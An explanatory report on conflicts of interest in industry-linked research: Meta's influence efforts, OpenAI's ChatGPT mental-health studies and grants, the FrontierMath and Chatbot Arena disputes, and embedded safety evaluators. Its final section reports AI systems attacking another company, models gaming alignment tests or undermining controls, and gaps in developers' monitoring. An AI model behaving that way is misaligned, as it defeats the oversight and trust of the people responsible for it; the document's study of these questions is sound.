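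Other documents discuss work with the National Academies, which advise the US government on science. Meta's staff hoped to get credit for proposing an assessment of social media and young people's mental health, and to "greatly shape" its questions. As a fallback, they considered using another group and making sure it did not evaluate product features. This would have deliberately diverted research from the platform's design, whereas the study of 295 articles could not establish intent. However, the plans are not evidence that the National Academies went along with them. O'Connor also has a professional stake in how people read these documents, because they support the argument of her papers.

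According to Law360's *Meta Docs Reveal Plan To Discredit Teen-Harm Critic Haidt*, Meta also set a goal of getting academics to "disavow" Jonathan Haidt, a psychologist who blames social media for a decline in teenagers' mental health. One executive hoped that a "Gellman", apparently the statistician Andrew Gelman, would write a critical article. Gelman said nobody at Meta had ever contacted him about Haidt. Candice Odgers, a psychologist who has criticised Haidt's book, said Meta had never approached her to influence her public statements about the research. Heer (2026), in *Meta Executives Met to 'Get the Academic Community to Disavow' Jonathan Haidt*, notes that even if Meta tried to turn opinion against Haidt, his research may be weaker than he believes. Critics who never dealt with Meta now have to defend their independence, which draws attention away from their evidence.

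## Chatbot makers and research on users' mental health

OpenAI holds ChatGPT conversations about loneliness, delusions and suicide. In 2025 it worked with university researchers to publish two studies on emotional use of ChatGPT, then published its own estimates of how many users show signs of a mental health crisis. It has since begun paying outside researchers to study the subject.

### A four-week trial of ChatGPT

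*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu et al., 2025) tested whether different versions of ChatGPT affect people's loneliness and dependence differently. It is a vendor study because four of its authors worked at OpenAI, which also supplied the accounts. Seven others worked at the MIT Media Lab. The acknowledgements name no funder, so readers cannot tell who paid the participants their $100 each.

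1. US adults recruited online agreed to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days.
2. Chance decided whether each person got text, a neutral voice or a more expressive "engaging" voice.
3. Chance also decided whether they discussed set personal topics, set impersonal topics or whatever they liked.
4. Surveys measured their loneliness, their contact with other people, their emotional dependence on the chatbot and their compulsive use of it.

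The researchers enrolled 2,539 people and analysed the 981 (39%) who finished the study and followed its rules. They excluded anyone who skipped the daily task three days in a row, for example. If people who disliked ChatGPT or felt worse were more likely to drop out, the results mostly describe those who had a better experience with it.

People who spent more time with ChatGPT ended the trial lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable, even after the researchers adjusted for starting levels of each. But the researchers did not assign how much time people spent, and people whose social lives were getting worse may have turned to the chatbot more. The link was also modest, with time spent accounting for less than 5% of the variation in how much people's contact with others changed.

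For a given amount of daily use, people using either voice were slightly less lonely and less dependent than people using text. The differences in loneliness were 0.03 and 0.04 points on a four-point scale. However, the engaging voice kept people talking longer, for an average of 6.2 minutes a day compared with 4.4 for text. Adjusting for time therefore excludes from the comparison one of the main ways an engaging voice might do harm. A company deciding whether to offer such a voice would need to know its total effect, including that of the extra minutes.

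Everyone in the trial used ChatGPT, so the trial cannot show whether using it is better or worse than not using it. On average, participants became less lonely and socialised less over the four weeks, but Fang and colleagues point out that holidays or the season could explain both changes. They followed good practice by pre-registering their questions, but those questions only compared versions of the product, so no answer could have shown that ChatGPT harms its users overall. Meta's deactivation study, by contrast, compared people who left the platforms with people who stayed.

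### Searching real conversations

Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) describe the companion study, led by OpenAI's own team, in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*. They wrote 25 questions for a language model to answer about conversations, such as whether the user seemed lonely or whether ChatGPT had called the user by a pet name. The model answered the detailed questions only if a broader one had turned up something emotional. They applied this method to over 3 million conversations and collected 4,076 survey responses.

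Most of the roughly 6,000 heavy users of ChatGPT's voice mode almost never had conversations with these signs. The signs appeared regularly in the top tenth of users, and a few people showed them in more than half of their conversations. An average across all users would not show how often the signs appeared in this group.

Combining the two studies also prevented a wrong conclusion about voice that could have been drawn from either one alone. In ordinary use, most emotional signs appeared three to ten times as often in voice conversations as in text. In the trial, which assigned people to voice or text at random, text conversations were more emotional. The difference in ordinary use therefore probably arises because people who want an emotional conversation choose voice, not because voice makes conversations more emotional. Researchers could not have made this comparison on a similar scale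 without OpenAI's help.

Outsiders had much better access to the trial's data than to the usage data. With participants' consent, OpenAI removed personal details from the trial conversations and gave them to the MIT team. In the usage study, the software ran inside OpenAI and the researchers kept only its labels. This protected users' privacy, but nobody outside the company can reread the conversations to check the labels. OpenAI had checked the software on a small set of its own examples. It also published the questions, so others can try them on conversations they collect.

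OpenAI and MIT Media Lab's joint blog post, *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional wellbeing in ChatGPT*, led with the finding that emotional engagement is "rare in real-world usage". The post described an analysis of "nearly 40 million ChatGPT interactions", but the paper reports about 36 million classifications of 3 million conversations, so the post seems to have counted each label as an interaction. It was otherwise candid about weaknesses, including the reliance on self-reports and the lack of peer review, and it reported the worse outcomes among heavy users. Even a rare problem could affect many people, because Phang and colleagues put ChatGPT's audience at over 400 million people a week, and one in a thousand of them would be 400,000 people.

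### How many users show signs of crisis

In October 2025, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* estimated the share of users who show signs of three such problems in a given week. Windows Central's *OpenAI's staggering mental health crisis revealed* noted that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had put the number of weekly users at 800 million that month, so the shares can be converted into numbers of people.

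| Signs in a user's conversations | Share of weekly users | People, out of 800 million |
|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Possibly heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

One person can show several signs, so adding up the rows would count some people more than once. The figures are based on what people wrote, not on diagnoses. Windows Central described the 560,000 as people turning to ChatGPT for mental health help, but someone in a manic episode may be asking about a business plan. The figures also don't show that ChatGPT caused these symptoms, which many people have without ever using a chatbot. OpenAI's *Helping teens learn, plan, and shape the future of AI* gave a total of 1.2 billion users in October 2026, but the 2025 shares may not apply to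 that total.

OpenAI warned that the estimates might change materially, and explained in a footnote that a system searching for something so rare has to tolerate some false alarms. It did not publish how many false alarms there were or how many real cases the system missed. Suppose the system flags 700 out of every million users, which is 0.07%. Very different realities could produce that number:

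1. If 300 of the million really show signs of psychosis or mania and the system finds 80% of them, that gives 240 correct flags. The other 460 are false alarms, an error rate of only 0.046% among everybody else.
2. If 1,000 really show such signs and the system finds 60% of them, that gives 600 correct flags and 100 false alarms.

Among 800 million users, the true number would be 240,000 in the first case and 800,000 in the second. OpenAI may have corrected for such errors, but readers cannot tell whether it did.

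To check the estimates, an outside team would need the definitions, the software, and a random sample of flagged conversations for independent clinicians to read. It would also need a sample of unflagged conversations, because only those reveal missed cases. That second sample would have to be large or well chosen. If the system misses three users in every 10,000, clinicians would find about three cases by reading the conversations of 10,000 unflagged users. Clinicians also disagree. When OpenAI asked experts whether ChatGPT's replies to people in distress were acceptable, the experts agreed with each other 71% to 77% of the time.

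All this could happen on OpenAI's own computers, with names removed. Researchers could also interview volunteers who download and share their ChatGPT histories, which requires no permission from OpenAI. The interviews would show how often the signs match a real illness. But people in a crisis are unlikely to volunteer, so this method could not show how common crises are.

In the same announcement, OpenAI reported that a new version of ChatGPT gave 65% to 80% fewer replies that fell short of its standards. OpenAI wrote those standards, with advice from clinicians, and measured the improvement. In its automated test on difficult conversations about psychosis and similar problems, compliance rose from 27% to 92%, so failures fell by 89%. Clinicians who rated replies in difficult conversations of this kind found 39% fewer bad ones. The two results are hard to compare because the automated test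 used the previous GPT-5 model as its baseline and the clinicians used the older GPT-4o. Both point to a real improvement, but its size depends heavily on who grades the replies and which models they compare.

### What independent studies have found

Some university experiments include a comparison group that doesn't use a chatbot. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas and colleagues, 2025) found that talking to a companion chatbot reduced loneliness about as much as talking to another person, and more than watching YouTube videos. *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (Heinz, Mackin and colleagues, 2025) studied 210 adults who had symptoms of depression or anxiety or were at risk of an eating disorder. About half got Therabot, a chatbot designed for therapy, and the rest went on a waiting list. After four weeks, symptoms had improved more in the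 Therabot group. The researchers were not selling a product, but their team at Dartmouth had built Therabot, so they had a professional stake in its success.

These results are more favourable to chatbots than those of the OpenAI and MIT trial, which is the opposite of what sponsorship bias would produce. The study designs explain much of the difference. De Freitas and colleagues measured how people felt just after a conversation, whereas the OpenAI and MIT trial measured loneliness over four weeks. A chatbot could cheer someone up each evening and still take the place of friends over a longer period. Therabot's users had symptoms to treat, and they were compared with people on a waiting list. People on a waiting list know they are not getting the treatment, which can make it look better than it is.

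Survey results are less favourable. *Generative AI Use and Depressive Symptoms Among US Adults* (Perlis et al., 2026) found more depressive symptoms among people who used AI every day. This fits the pattern among heavy users in OpenAI's studies and has the same weakness, since depression might lead people to use AI more.

On this evidence, OpenAI's studies do not look more favorable than independent ones. But none of the independent studies measured how many users show signs of psychosis or suicidal planning, so OpenAI's most alarming numbers cannot be compared with independent figures.

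Outsiders can test a chatbot's safeguards without user records. Dupré (2026), in *OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds*, reported that Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that reviews media for families, found that the product's protections did not work as promised. Such tests show what teenagers could encounter, but not how often they encounter it or how it affects them.

### Grants for research on teenagers

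The OpenAI and MIT studies excluded people who said they were under 18. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* announced a separate version for teenagers that automatically enrols anyone the company's software classifies as under 18. Three weeks later, the company offered to fund research on how AI affects that age group.

OpenAI's *Funding grants for new research into AI and teen development* (2026) set aside $5 million for studies of people aged 13 to 17, with up to $1 million for each project. The published terms leave several important matters open:

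| Matter | Published terms |
|---|---|
| Choice of projects | A panel of OpenAI's "internal experts and advisors" decides |
| Topics | Proposals should complement OpenAI's own research agenda, and studies of ChatGPT may get preference |
| Access to ChatGPT records | No terms |
| Review before publication | No terms, although grantees must send OpenAI an update in early 2027, with early findings where appropriate |
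| Publication | Strongly encouraged but not required |
| Other conditions | A grant agreement may add some |

One of the ten criteria is whether outsiders could trust a project's results, be they good or bad for AI companies. This gives reviewers a reason to fund a critical study. But the same reviewers work for or advise a provider of AI products, and OpenAI has not published how much weight each criterion carries. A researcher whose methods often find harm could score well on independence and still be rejected for low "complementarity", which would be enough to produce industrial selection.

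SmarterArticles' *The Experiment Already Running* (2026), a critical blog post, objects that OpenAI's grantees have no guaranteed right to publish and no duty to pre-register their studies. Both points matter because a grantee could leave an unwelcome result unpublished, or the grant agreement might restrict publication. The post also argues that four months between the award and the first update is too short for serious work with teenagers. This objection is weaker because OpenAI asks only for a progress report at that stage and lets applicants propose their own completion dates.

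OpenAI promised to notify the winners by 13 November 2026 but did not commit to naming them publicly. It did name recipients of an earlier €500,000 programme, according to its *Advancing youth safety in EMEA*. A public list would let outsiders compare the winners' earlier findings with those of other researchers in the field, which is the simplest check for industrial selection.

That same month, OpenAI accepted stricter terms when it pledged $2 million to an international research network. According to OpenAI's *Supporting research on AI and children's safety*, the network's teams control their own conclusions, and their findings will be published even if negative or inconclusive. OpenAI could have included both conditions in its own programme.

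### Whether researchers should take the money

Researchers want more funding. In an earlier programme, *Funding grants for new research into AI and mental health* (2025), OpenAI offered up to $2 million and received more than 1,000 applications. If the average award were $50,000, the money would cover 40 projects, or about 4% of applications. Many useful studies may have no other sponsor, and a company-funded study of teenagers that starts in 2027 could be more useful than an independently funded one that starts in 2030.

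Matias and Epps (2025) argued in *Beware of OpenAI's 'Grantwashing' on AI Harms* that the earlier programme's awards of $5,000 to $100,000 were too small for good research on mental health, for which the median US federal grant was $642,918 in 2024. Small studies tend to be inconclusive, which can help a company accused of harm, as it helped tobacco companies. This objection largely does not apply to the newer programme, because its biggest awards exceed the federal median.

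Their other objections still apply. OpenAI was withholding its records of how people use ChatGPT, which researchers needed most. Taking company money can also prevent researchers from gathering other evidence. In their own research, Matias and Epps found that grieving families who blame technology firms for a death refuse to talk to scientists those firms fund. They propose that AI companies instead commit 3% to 5% of their research budgets to independent safety research. As academics in this field, they might benefit from such a fund, but that does not weaken their point about the records.

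Access to real conversations is usually the best reason to work with a chatbot maker, and the MIT team had that access for the trial. The grants for research on teenagers offer only money. OpenAI separately gives researchers credits to use its public models, which let them study how a model replies to invented teenagers but not what real teenagers write to it.

The suggested research topics have improved. OpenAI (2025) listed nine for the 2025 programme, including slang that safeguards might miss and the right tone for young users. All could help make ChatGPT safer, but none directly addressed whether using it worsens people's mental health, though the list was only illustrative. The 2026 programme explicitly invites studies of how different patterns of use relate to teenagers' development.

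Outsiders may eventually learn more from legal demands than from grants. In September 2025, according to SmarterArticles, the US Federal Trade Commission ordered OpenAI and six other companies to provide statistics on sensitive conversations with minors. Several US states are also suing OpenAI, and their cases could make internal research public, as lawsuits against Meta did.

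## Benchmarks funded or previewed by the companies they test

Anyone with access to an AI model can test its abilities, whereas only OpenAI can search ChatGPT's records. A *benchmark* is a standard test for AI models, such as a set of mathematics problems with known answers. Developers announce benchmark scores when they launch a model, and journalists, investors and customers take a high score to mean that the product works, much as doctors do with a successful drug trial.

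A score can mislead even if the developer reports it accurately. If the answers were in the training data, the model may be reproducing them instead of solving the problems. The developer may also have tested many versions and published only the best result, or run the test with far more computing power than its customers will get.

### OpenAI's role in FrontierMath

The research institute Epoch AI announced FrontierMath, a math benchmark, in November 2024. A typical problem takes a specialist several hours, and Epoch AI reported that the models of the time solved less than 2% of the problems. Almost all the problems were unpublished, so a model could not have found their answers online. On 20 December, OpenAI announced its o3 model and said the model had solved over 25%.

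Epoch AI first disclosed OpenAI's funding of the FrontierMath benchmark on the day OpenAI announced o3. In *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, Epoch explained that its contract required OpenAI's permission to reveal the company's involvement. Epoch had asked for permission before announcing the benchmark in November but received it only shortly before the o3 announcement. It did not explain who could see the problems until January 2025, after a post on the forum LessWrong, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, had raised the question.

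OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them. It could see all the problems and all but 50 of the solutions, which Epoch planned to withhold. Epoch could test any company's models and publish the results, so OpenAI could not block a bad score. But Epoch needed OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else, so OpenAI's competitors did not get the same preview.

Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems did not know about this arrangement. They had signed agreements to keep the problems confidential, and most believed that only Epoch would use them, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*. Epoch's contract allowed it to tell them that an AI company was paying, but Epoch did not consistently do so. Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch admitted in a reply to *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI* that it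 should have insisted on being open with them.

Besiroglu also said that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train models on the problems. That agreement still allows other uses, such as testing several versions of a model on the problems and keeping the one that does best. An OpenAI researcher said the company had not used FrontierMath to guide the development of o3 at all, but outsiders cannot check this. Developers do benefit from uncontaminated tests, as Besiroglu argued, because a company that trains on its own test no longer knows how good its model is, but they also benefit from a record score at launch.

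Epoch held back 50 solutions to allow an independent check, but it had not finished that set when OpenAI announced o3. The project's lead mathematician said he believed OpenAI's figure, but that Epoch could not vouch for it before running its own test.

### Two scores for o3

OpenAI released o3 in April 2025. Epoch tested the released model and found that it solved about 10% of the problems, well under half the share OpenAI had announced.

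One possible explanation is that the problems had changed. OpenAI used a version of FrontierMath with 180 problems, according to a version history on the wiki systems-analysis.ru. Epoch used 290 private problems from the completed set of 300. A short calculation shows how much this could matter:

1. Solving 10% of 290 problems means solving about 29.
2. If all 29 were among the original 180, the released model's score on those would be 29 / 180 = 16%.
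3. OpenAI's 25% corresponds to about 45 of the 180.

The change of problems could therefore explain only part of the gap. A gap would remain even if Epoch had included the ten public problems it left out and the model had solved them all.

Computing power is another likely cause. OpenAI had said at the announcement that the 25% came from a setting that used a great deal of it. More computing power lets a model reason for longer or make several attempts at each problem. In a later test on Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro solved six of 48 very hard problems in each of two runs, and eight different problems across both.

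The model had also changed. OpenAI said it had tuned the released version of o3 for speed and everyday use, and the organisation behind another benchmark, ARC-AGI, said that version was not the model it had tested in December.

None of these explanations involves cheating. The released model's low score is also some evidence against it, because OpenAI had access to most of the 290 problems and a model that had memorised the solutions would probably have solved far more than 10%. The announced figure was still a poor guide to how well the product customers received four months later would perform.

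### How Epoch runs FrontierMath in 2026

Epoch promised to tell future contributors about industry funding and data access before they take part, and to disclose both publicly. On its results page, Epoch now states that OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has exclusive access to part of it, and links to a statement on conflicts of interest.

Epoch also held back more when OpenAI paid for Tier 4, an extension with 50 even harder problems. OpenAI got 28 of the 48 private problems with their solutions, and Epoch kept the other 20 problems and their solutions to itself. In the original plan, OpenAI would have seen the held-back problems without their answers, so its staff could still have worked them out.

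A model that does much better on the 28 problems OpenAI can see than on the other 20 would arouse suspicion, but such a small set can reveal only a large advantage. Suppose a model solves eight of the 48. If OpenAI's access makes no difference, about 4.7 of the eight would be among the 28 on average, but six or more would be there by chance about a quarter of the time.

In June 2026 Epoch AI released an update that addressed its own errors in 42% of the problems, many more than the held-back set covered. It corrected 135 of the original 350 problems and removed 12, leaving 338. Scores from before the update, including both of o3's, are therefore not directly comparable with later ones. Wrong answers in the key usually lower the score of a model that solves the problems without having seen the key. They can also help expose memorisation, because a model trained on the key would tend to repeat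 its mistakes.

By September 2026, AI models had solved every FrontierMath Tier 4 problem at least once, and Epoch had declared the test saturated, according to 新浪网's *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026), a Chinese news report. The o3 scores are now only of historical interest.

Epoch's newer benchmarks use questions that nobody has solved, so there are no answers for a sponsor to see or leak. Burnham's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* describes 68 problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős that were still open in August 2026. A model must prove or disprove each statement in Lean, a language that lets a computer check the proof. It must do so within a fixed budget, which prevents a company from raising its score by spending more on computing.

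### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena ranks models by popular vote. A visitor types a request, receives answers from two anonymous models and picks the better one. The site began in 2023 as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley, and now belongs to a company called Arena, formerly LMArena. Its ranking influences investment and product launches, according to TechCrunch's *The PhD students who became the judges of the AI industry*.

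Arena turns the votes into scores with the *Bradley–Terry model*, which estimates each competitor's strength from wins and losses and takes account of how strong its opponents were. On the usual scale, the chance that model A beats model B is:

1 / (1 + 10^((B's score − A's score) / 400))

Equal scores give each model a 50% chance, and a lead of 100 points gives the stronger one 64%.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined data on 2 million of these contests and 243 models. It found that companies could enter unreleased versions under code names, see the scores privately and publish only the score of the version they released. Meta published selectively within a single product launch. It had 27 private versions on the site in the run-up to its Llama 4 release in April 2025, and only one became public, in second place, according to the paper's conference version.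 Google had ten private versions on the site between January and March that year.

### The best of 27 equal versions

Suppose that all 27 versions had been equally good, so that only luck separated their scores.

1. With n votes against evenly matched opponents, a score has a standard error of about 347 / √n points. For 1,000 votes, that is 11 points.
2. A single version has a 2.3% chance of scoring more than two standard errors above its true level. The chance that at least one of 27 does so is 1 − 0.9772²⁷ ≈ 46%.
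3. On average, the highest of 27 draws from a bell curve lies 2.0 standard errors above the centre. The company would therefore publish a score about 22 points too high.

A model with a 22-point lead over another wins only 53% of their contests, but many models have similar scores, so 22 points can move a model up several places. Singh and colleagues showed this by entering two identical copies of a model from Cohere, an AI company. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them.

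Arena correctly noted in its reply that these two scores were within each other's margins of error, but a company that can pick the higher score still benefits from random variation.

Arena estimated that luck added only about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes. The formula above gives a similar figure, 14 points, because more votes reduce the noise. The two sides' results on luck are therefore compatible, and the size of the gain depends mostly on how many votes a company collects before choosing.

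Singh and colleagues also reported much larger gains from a simulation, but these figures are less reliable. They give a gain of about 100 points for ten versions in their summary of results, but about 50 points for 20 versions in the main text. Arena objects in its technical response, *Feedback on Figure 7*, that the result depends on how widely the researchers assumed the scores would vary. A gain of 50 points from 20 versions requires a standard deviation of about 27 points, more than twice the noise from 1,000 votes. The rest of the variation would have to come from real differences between the versions, and Arena argues that helping a company find its best model is part of a benchmark's purpose.

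This defence is reasonable if the company then releases the version that voters liked. Meta did not do so with Llama 4. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), Arena said that Meta should have made it clearer that the ranked model was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". Arena published more than 2,000 of its contests and added the version that people could download.

Private testing also gives companies access to visitors' requests, which they can use for training. Singh and colleagues trained a small model on a mixture that was 70% Arena data, and its win rate on a related test, ArenaHard, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Arena replied that ArenaHard uses a fixed set of 500 requests and an AI judge instead of human voters. The experiment therefore shows that a model can learn to do well on that test, but not how much it would gain in the public ranking.

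The critics also had a stake in the dispute, since eight of the paper's 13 authors worked at Cohere, whose models compete in the ranking. They disclosed that the study grew out of their own experience of submitting models. They believed that only some companies knew about private testing, and found no academic laboratory using it. Arena said its policy had been public since March 2024 and was open to everyone, and that it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere in 2025, two to three times as many as for OpenAI or xAI. Cohere's interest is a reason to check which complaints the paper emphasises, but it does not change the statistical effect of choosing the best of several scores.

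### Changes to the ranking

Singh and colleagues made five recommendations. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, the company's policy in 2026, adopts some of them:

| Recommendation | Arena's policy in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Publish every score, including those of private versions | Arena gives private results only to the developer, which can withdraw a version during testing |
| Set a public limit on private versions, such as three at a time | Developers can test several versions, with no stated number |
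| Remove equal shares of proprietary and open models | No such rule |
| Show models to voters fairly, giving priority to uncertain scores | Public models typically have equal chances of appearing, with some adjustments |
| List every model removed from the contests | Arena keeps a public list |

To address the bias from luck, Arena also marks the score of any model that a company tested privately before release as preliminary until enough new votes arrive. The new votes are independent of the lucky result, so adding 2,000 of them to the original 1,000 would shrink the 22-point bias to about 7, and counting only the new votes would remove it. But readers may remember the launch-day ranking better than the corrected one.

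Arena now has a rule to address the Llama 4 problem. A company that wants a public score before general release must confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release. If the two turn out to differ, Arena removes the score until it can test the released model.

### Who funds Arena

Arena earns money from companies that it ranks. In September 2025 it began selling detailed evaluations to AI developers and other businesses. *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026) reported that annualised revenue had reached $100 million by June 2026. When Arena introduced the service, it promised to evaluate all publicly released models by the same method, regardless of commercial interest. It has a business reason to keep that promise, because customers would pay less for evaluations if nobody trusted the ranking. But it also has a reason to avoid rules that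 its biggest customers dislike, such as a ban on withholding scores.

LMArena's investors are mostly venture capital firms. Felicis and the University of California's investment office led a $150 million round announced in January 2026. Lightspeed and Khosla Ventures led a $200 million round in October, which valued the company at $3.1 billion, according to *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026). TechCrunch describes the ranked companies as Arena's "backers", but OpenAI, Google and Anthropic are not among the investors named in either round, so the word may refer to their payments as customers. Arena does have indirect ties to two of these companies through its investors. Khosla Ventures was an early investor in OpenAI, and Lightspeed led a funding round for Anthropic in 2025.

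## Safety evaluators and the developers they assess

Safety evaluators try to find out what damage a model could do. The model's developer holds much of the evidence they need, including unreleased models, training records and the software that monitors the developer's own AI agents. The developer usually decides which outsiders see this evidence and how much of it they can publish.

### What a developer gains from a safety finding

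Drug companies want their drugs to work, and cigarette companies wanted doubt about whether smoking was harmful. An AI developer's interest is harder to predict. A finding of low risk helps the developer justify releasing a model, but a warning can also help. A model that worries governments sounds powerful to customers and investors, and the warning may support regulation that the company wants.

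In November 2026, METR published a report on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Pip White, Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, called the findings serious in a letter to a parliamentary committee, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (White, 2026), and said that Anthropic broadly agreed with them. White linked the findings to the chief executive's proposals for AI laws, including a speed limit on AI systems that improve themselves. The same findings suggest that Anthropic's products are improving quickly, which would please investors.

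Anthropic has also given $40 million to Public First Action, a group that promotes AI safeguards, on terms that bar it from using the money to influence elections (Anthropic, 2026). None of this is evidence of bad faith, because a company that sincerely feared its own technology might do the same. But an alarming finding about AI in general doesn't necessarily go against a developer's interest.

A developer has the clearest reason to influence unfavorable findings about its own products. It doesn't gain from a report that its safeguards are worse than its competitors', or that its new model isn't fit to release.

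Some reassuring findings come from experiments that leave little room for judgement. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong and colleagues, February 2026) reports a randomized trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. Help from AI models made no significant difference to whether they completed a core set of biology tasks. But the trial could have missed a sizeable effect. If it had two equal groups and about half the people in each completed a task, the confidence interval would extend about 16 percentage points either side of the observed difference. The trial also tested models from mid-2025, which are now well out of date.

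### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic publishes reports on the risks from its own models, and METR, the nonprofit behind the coding trials, reviews some of them. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined Anthropic's August 2026 report on *misalignment*, when a model pursues goals its developer did not intend. Anthropic had concluded that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low as of July.

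METR's best guess was that this conclusion was right, mainly because the models were not capable enough to do such harm. It gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards or to the training meant to make its models behave well. Capabilities are growing, and if the next model is much more capable, the main reason for METR's agreement will be weaker even if nothing else changes.

Jurkovic and colleagues called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. A report whose methods would miss a higher risk can still correctly conclude that the risk is low, but its evidence doesn't support that conclusion.

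The public version also left out some examples that led METR to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic may have had good reason to withhold them, since a list of gaps in its monitoring could help attackers, or reach future models through their training data. But anyone who read only the public version would have had too favourable a view of the monitoring, even if every sentence they read was true.

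Anthropic had the right to veto this review and to redact any part of it. According to Jurkovic and colleagues, it redacted nothing, and METR made minor changes after receiving its comments but did not alter any conclusion. This is evidence that Anthropic tolerates criticism, but it is hard to tell how strong, because the public might never hear of a review that Anthropic had vetoed. The review was also fairly light, since METR worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and could judge the argument but not search the company's records for evidence that the report omitted.

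METR has published other unwelcome findings about developers that cooperate with it. In its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, which covered a report from February 2026, METR said that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion that there was very little catastrophic risk from its models automating research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covered the August report, METR agreed that the risk had been low in July but thought Anthropic's models might already have crossed the company's own early warning threshold. METR's *Updates* also lists two exercises, one at Anthropic and one at OpenAI, in which testers spent three weeks looking for weaknesses in the developer's internal monitoring and found new vulnerabilities.

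Safety reviews depend heavily on expert judgement. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argued that it is premature to talk of "auditing" AI companies, because researchers have no settled way to measure whether a powerful system might try to escape human control. Companies report results on alignment tests, but their training may only have taught the models to do well on those tests. Cotra works at METR but was giving her own views. If she is right, evaluators' conflicts of interest matter more in AI safety than in drug testing, because readers of a safety review often have to trust the reviewer. Readers of a drug trial can check whether the researchers kept to the main outcome they chose in advance.

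### What evaluators can see and publish

An *embedded evaluator* is an outside assessor who has employee-like access to an AI company. Anthropic promised in September 2026 to admit such evaluators, and Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI. Altman made his pledge after details emerged of an attack by OpenAI's autonomous systems on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that six METR staff were getting this access. Anthropic compared them to the government examiners who work inside large banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators, including the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, have less access and more limited rights to publish. Anthropic also says that evaluators should not hold shares in the company they assess.

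METR's report on the speed of Anthropic's research, published three weeks later, was heavily redacted and shows how much a company can remove. METR could freely state its main conclusions about risk and say whether they depended on redacted information. It also listed the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. Anthropic's stated purpose for the redactions was narrow, but most of the good evidence about how a company builds its models is a trade secret.

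Liam Byrne, who chairs the UK parliamentary committee, asked Anthropic for the full report. White refused on 4 December but accepted that the redactions make it hard for others to verify METR's work. In *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, Byrne (2026) replied the same day that a reason not to publish something is not a reason to withhold it from a committee that would keep it confidential, and asked for a confidential copy by 11 December. Anthropic had already trusted METR's staff with the material, so it evidently considers confidential sharing possible in some cases.

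OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November 2026, named four assessors: METR and Transluce, which are nonprofits; Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour; and Goodfire, which studies how models work internally. Each has an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

In *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce says its staff will spend six weeks reviewing the tests that OpenAI uses to detect deception, manipulation and similar behaviour. They can examine selected tests, many records of past runs and a few models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally. OpenAI has to approve each staff member. Transluce can ask for more access during the review, and will report publicly what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. It says the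 access it has been given is not comparable to "employee-like" access.

The agreement also prevents Transluce from publishing any results about internal-only models, so the public would not learn from the report if Transluce found a serious problem in one of them. But Transluce will give its full findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so OpenAI's managers could not keep such a problem to themselves.

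Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a longer stay, in which six people will spend four months studying whether models try to undermine the controls on them. OpenAI agreed to let Apollo publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. Apollo has already worked with OpenAI to test methods for preventing this behaviour. That experience should help its staff find problems, but it also gives them a professional stake in the methods they will now assess.

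| Assessment | What the evaluators could see | The company's power over publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR's misalignment review of Anthropic, October 2026 | Anthropic's internal risk report | Veto and redaction, neither used |
| METR's report on Anthropic's research, November 2026 | Extensive internal data and documents | Redaction of non-public information, used widely |
| Transluce at OpenAI, from December 2026 | A handful of models, selected tests and records | Redaction, and no results on internal-only models |
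| Apollo Research at OpenAI, four months | Training, tests and internal use, within set rules | Redaction and requests for delay |

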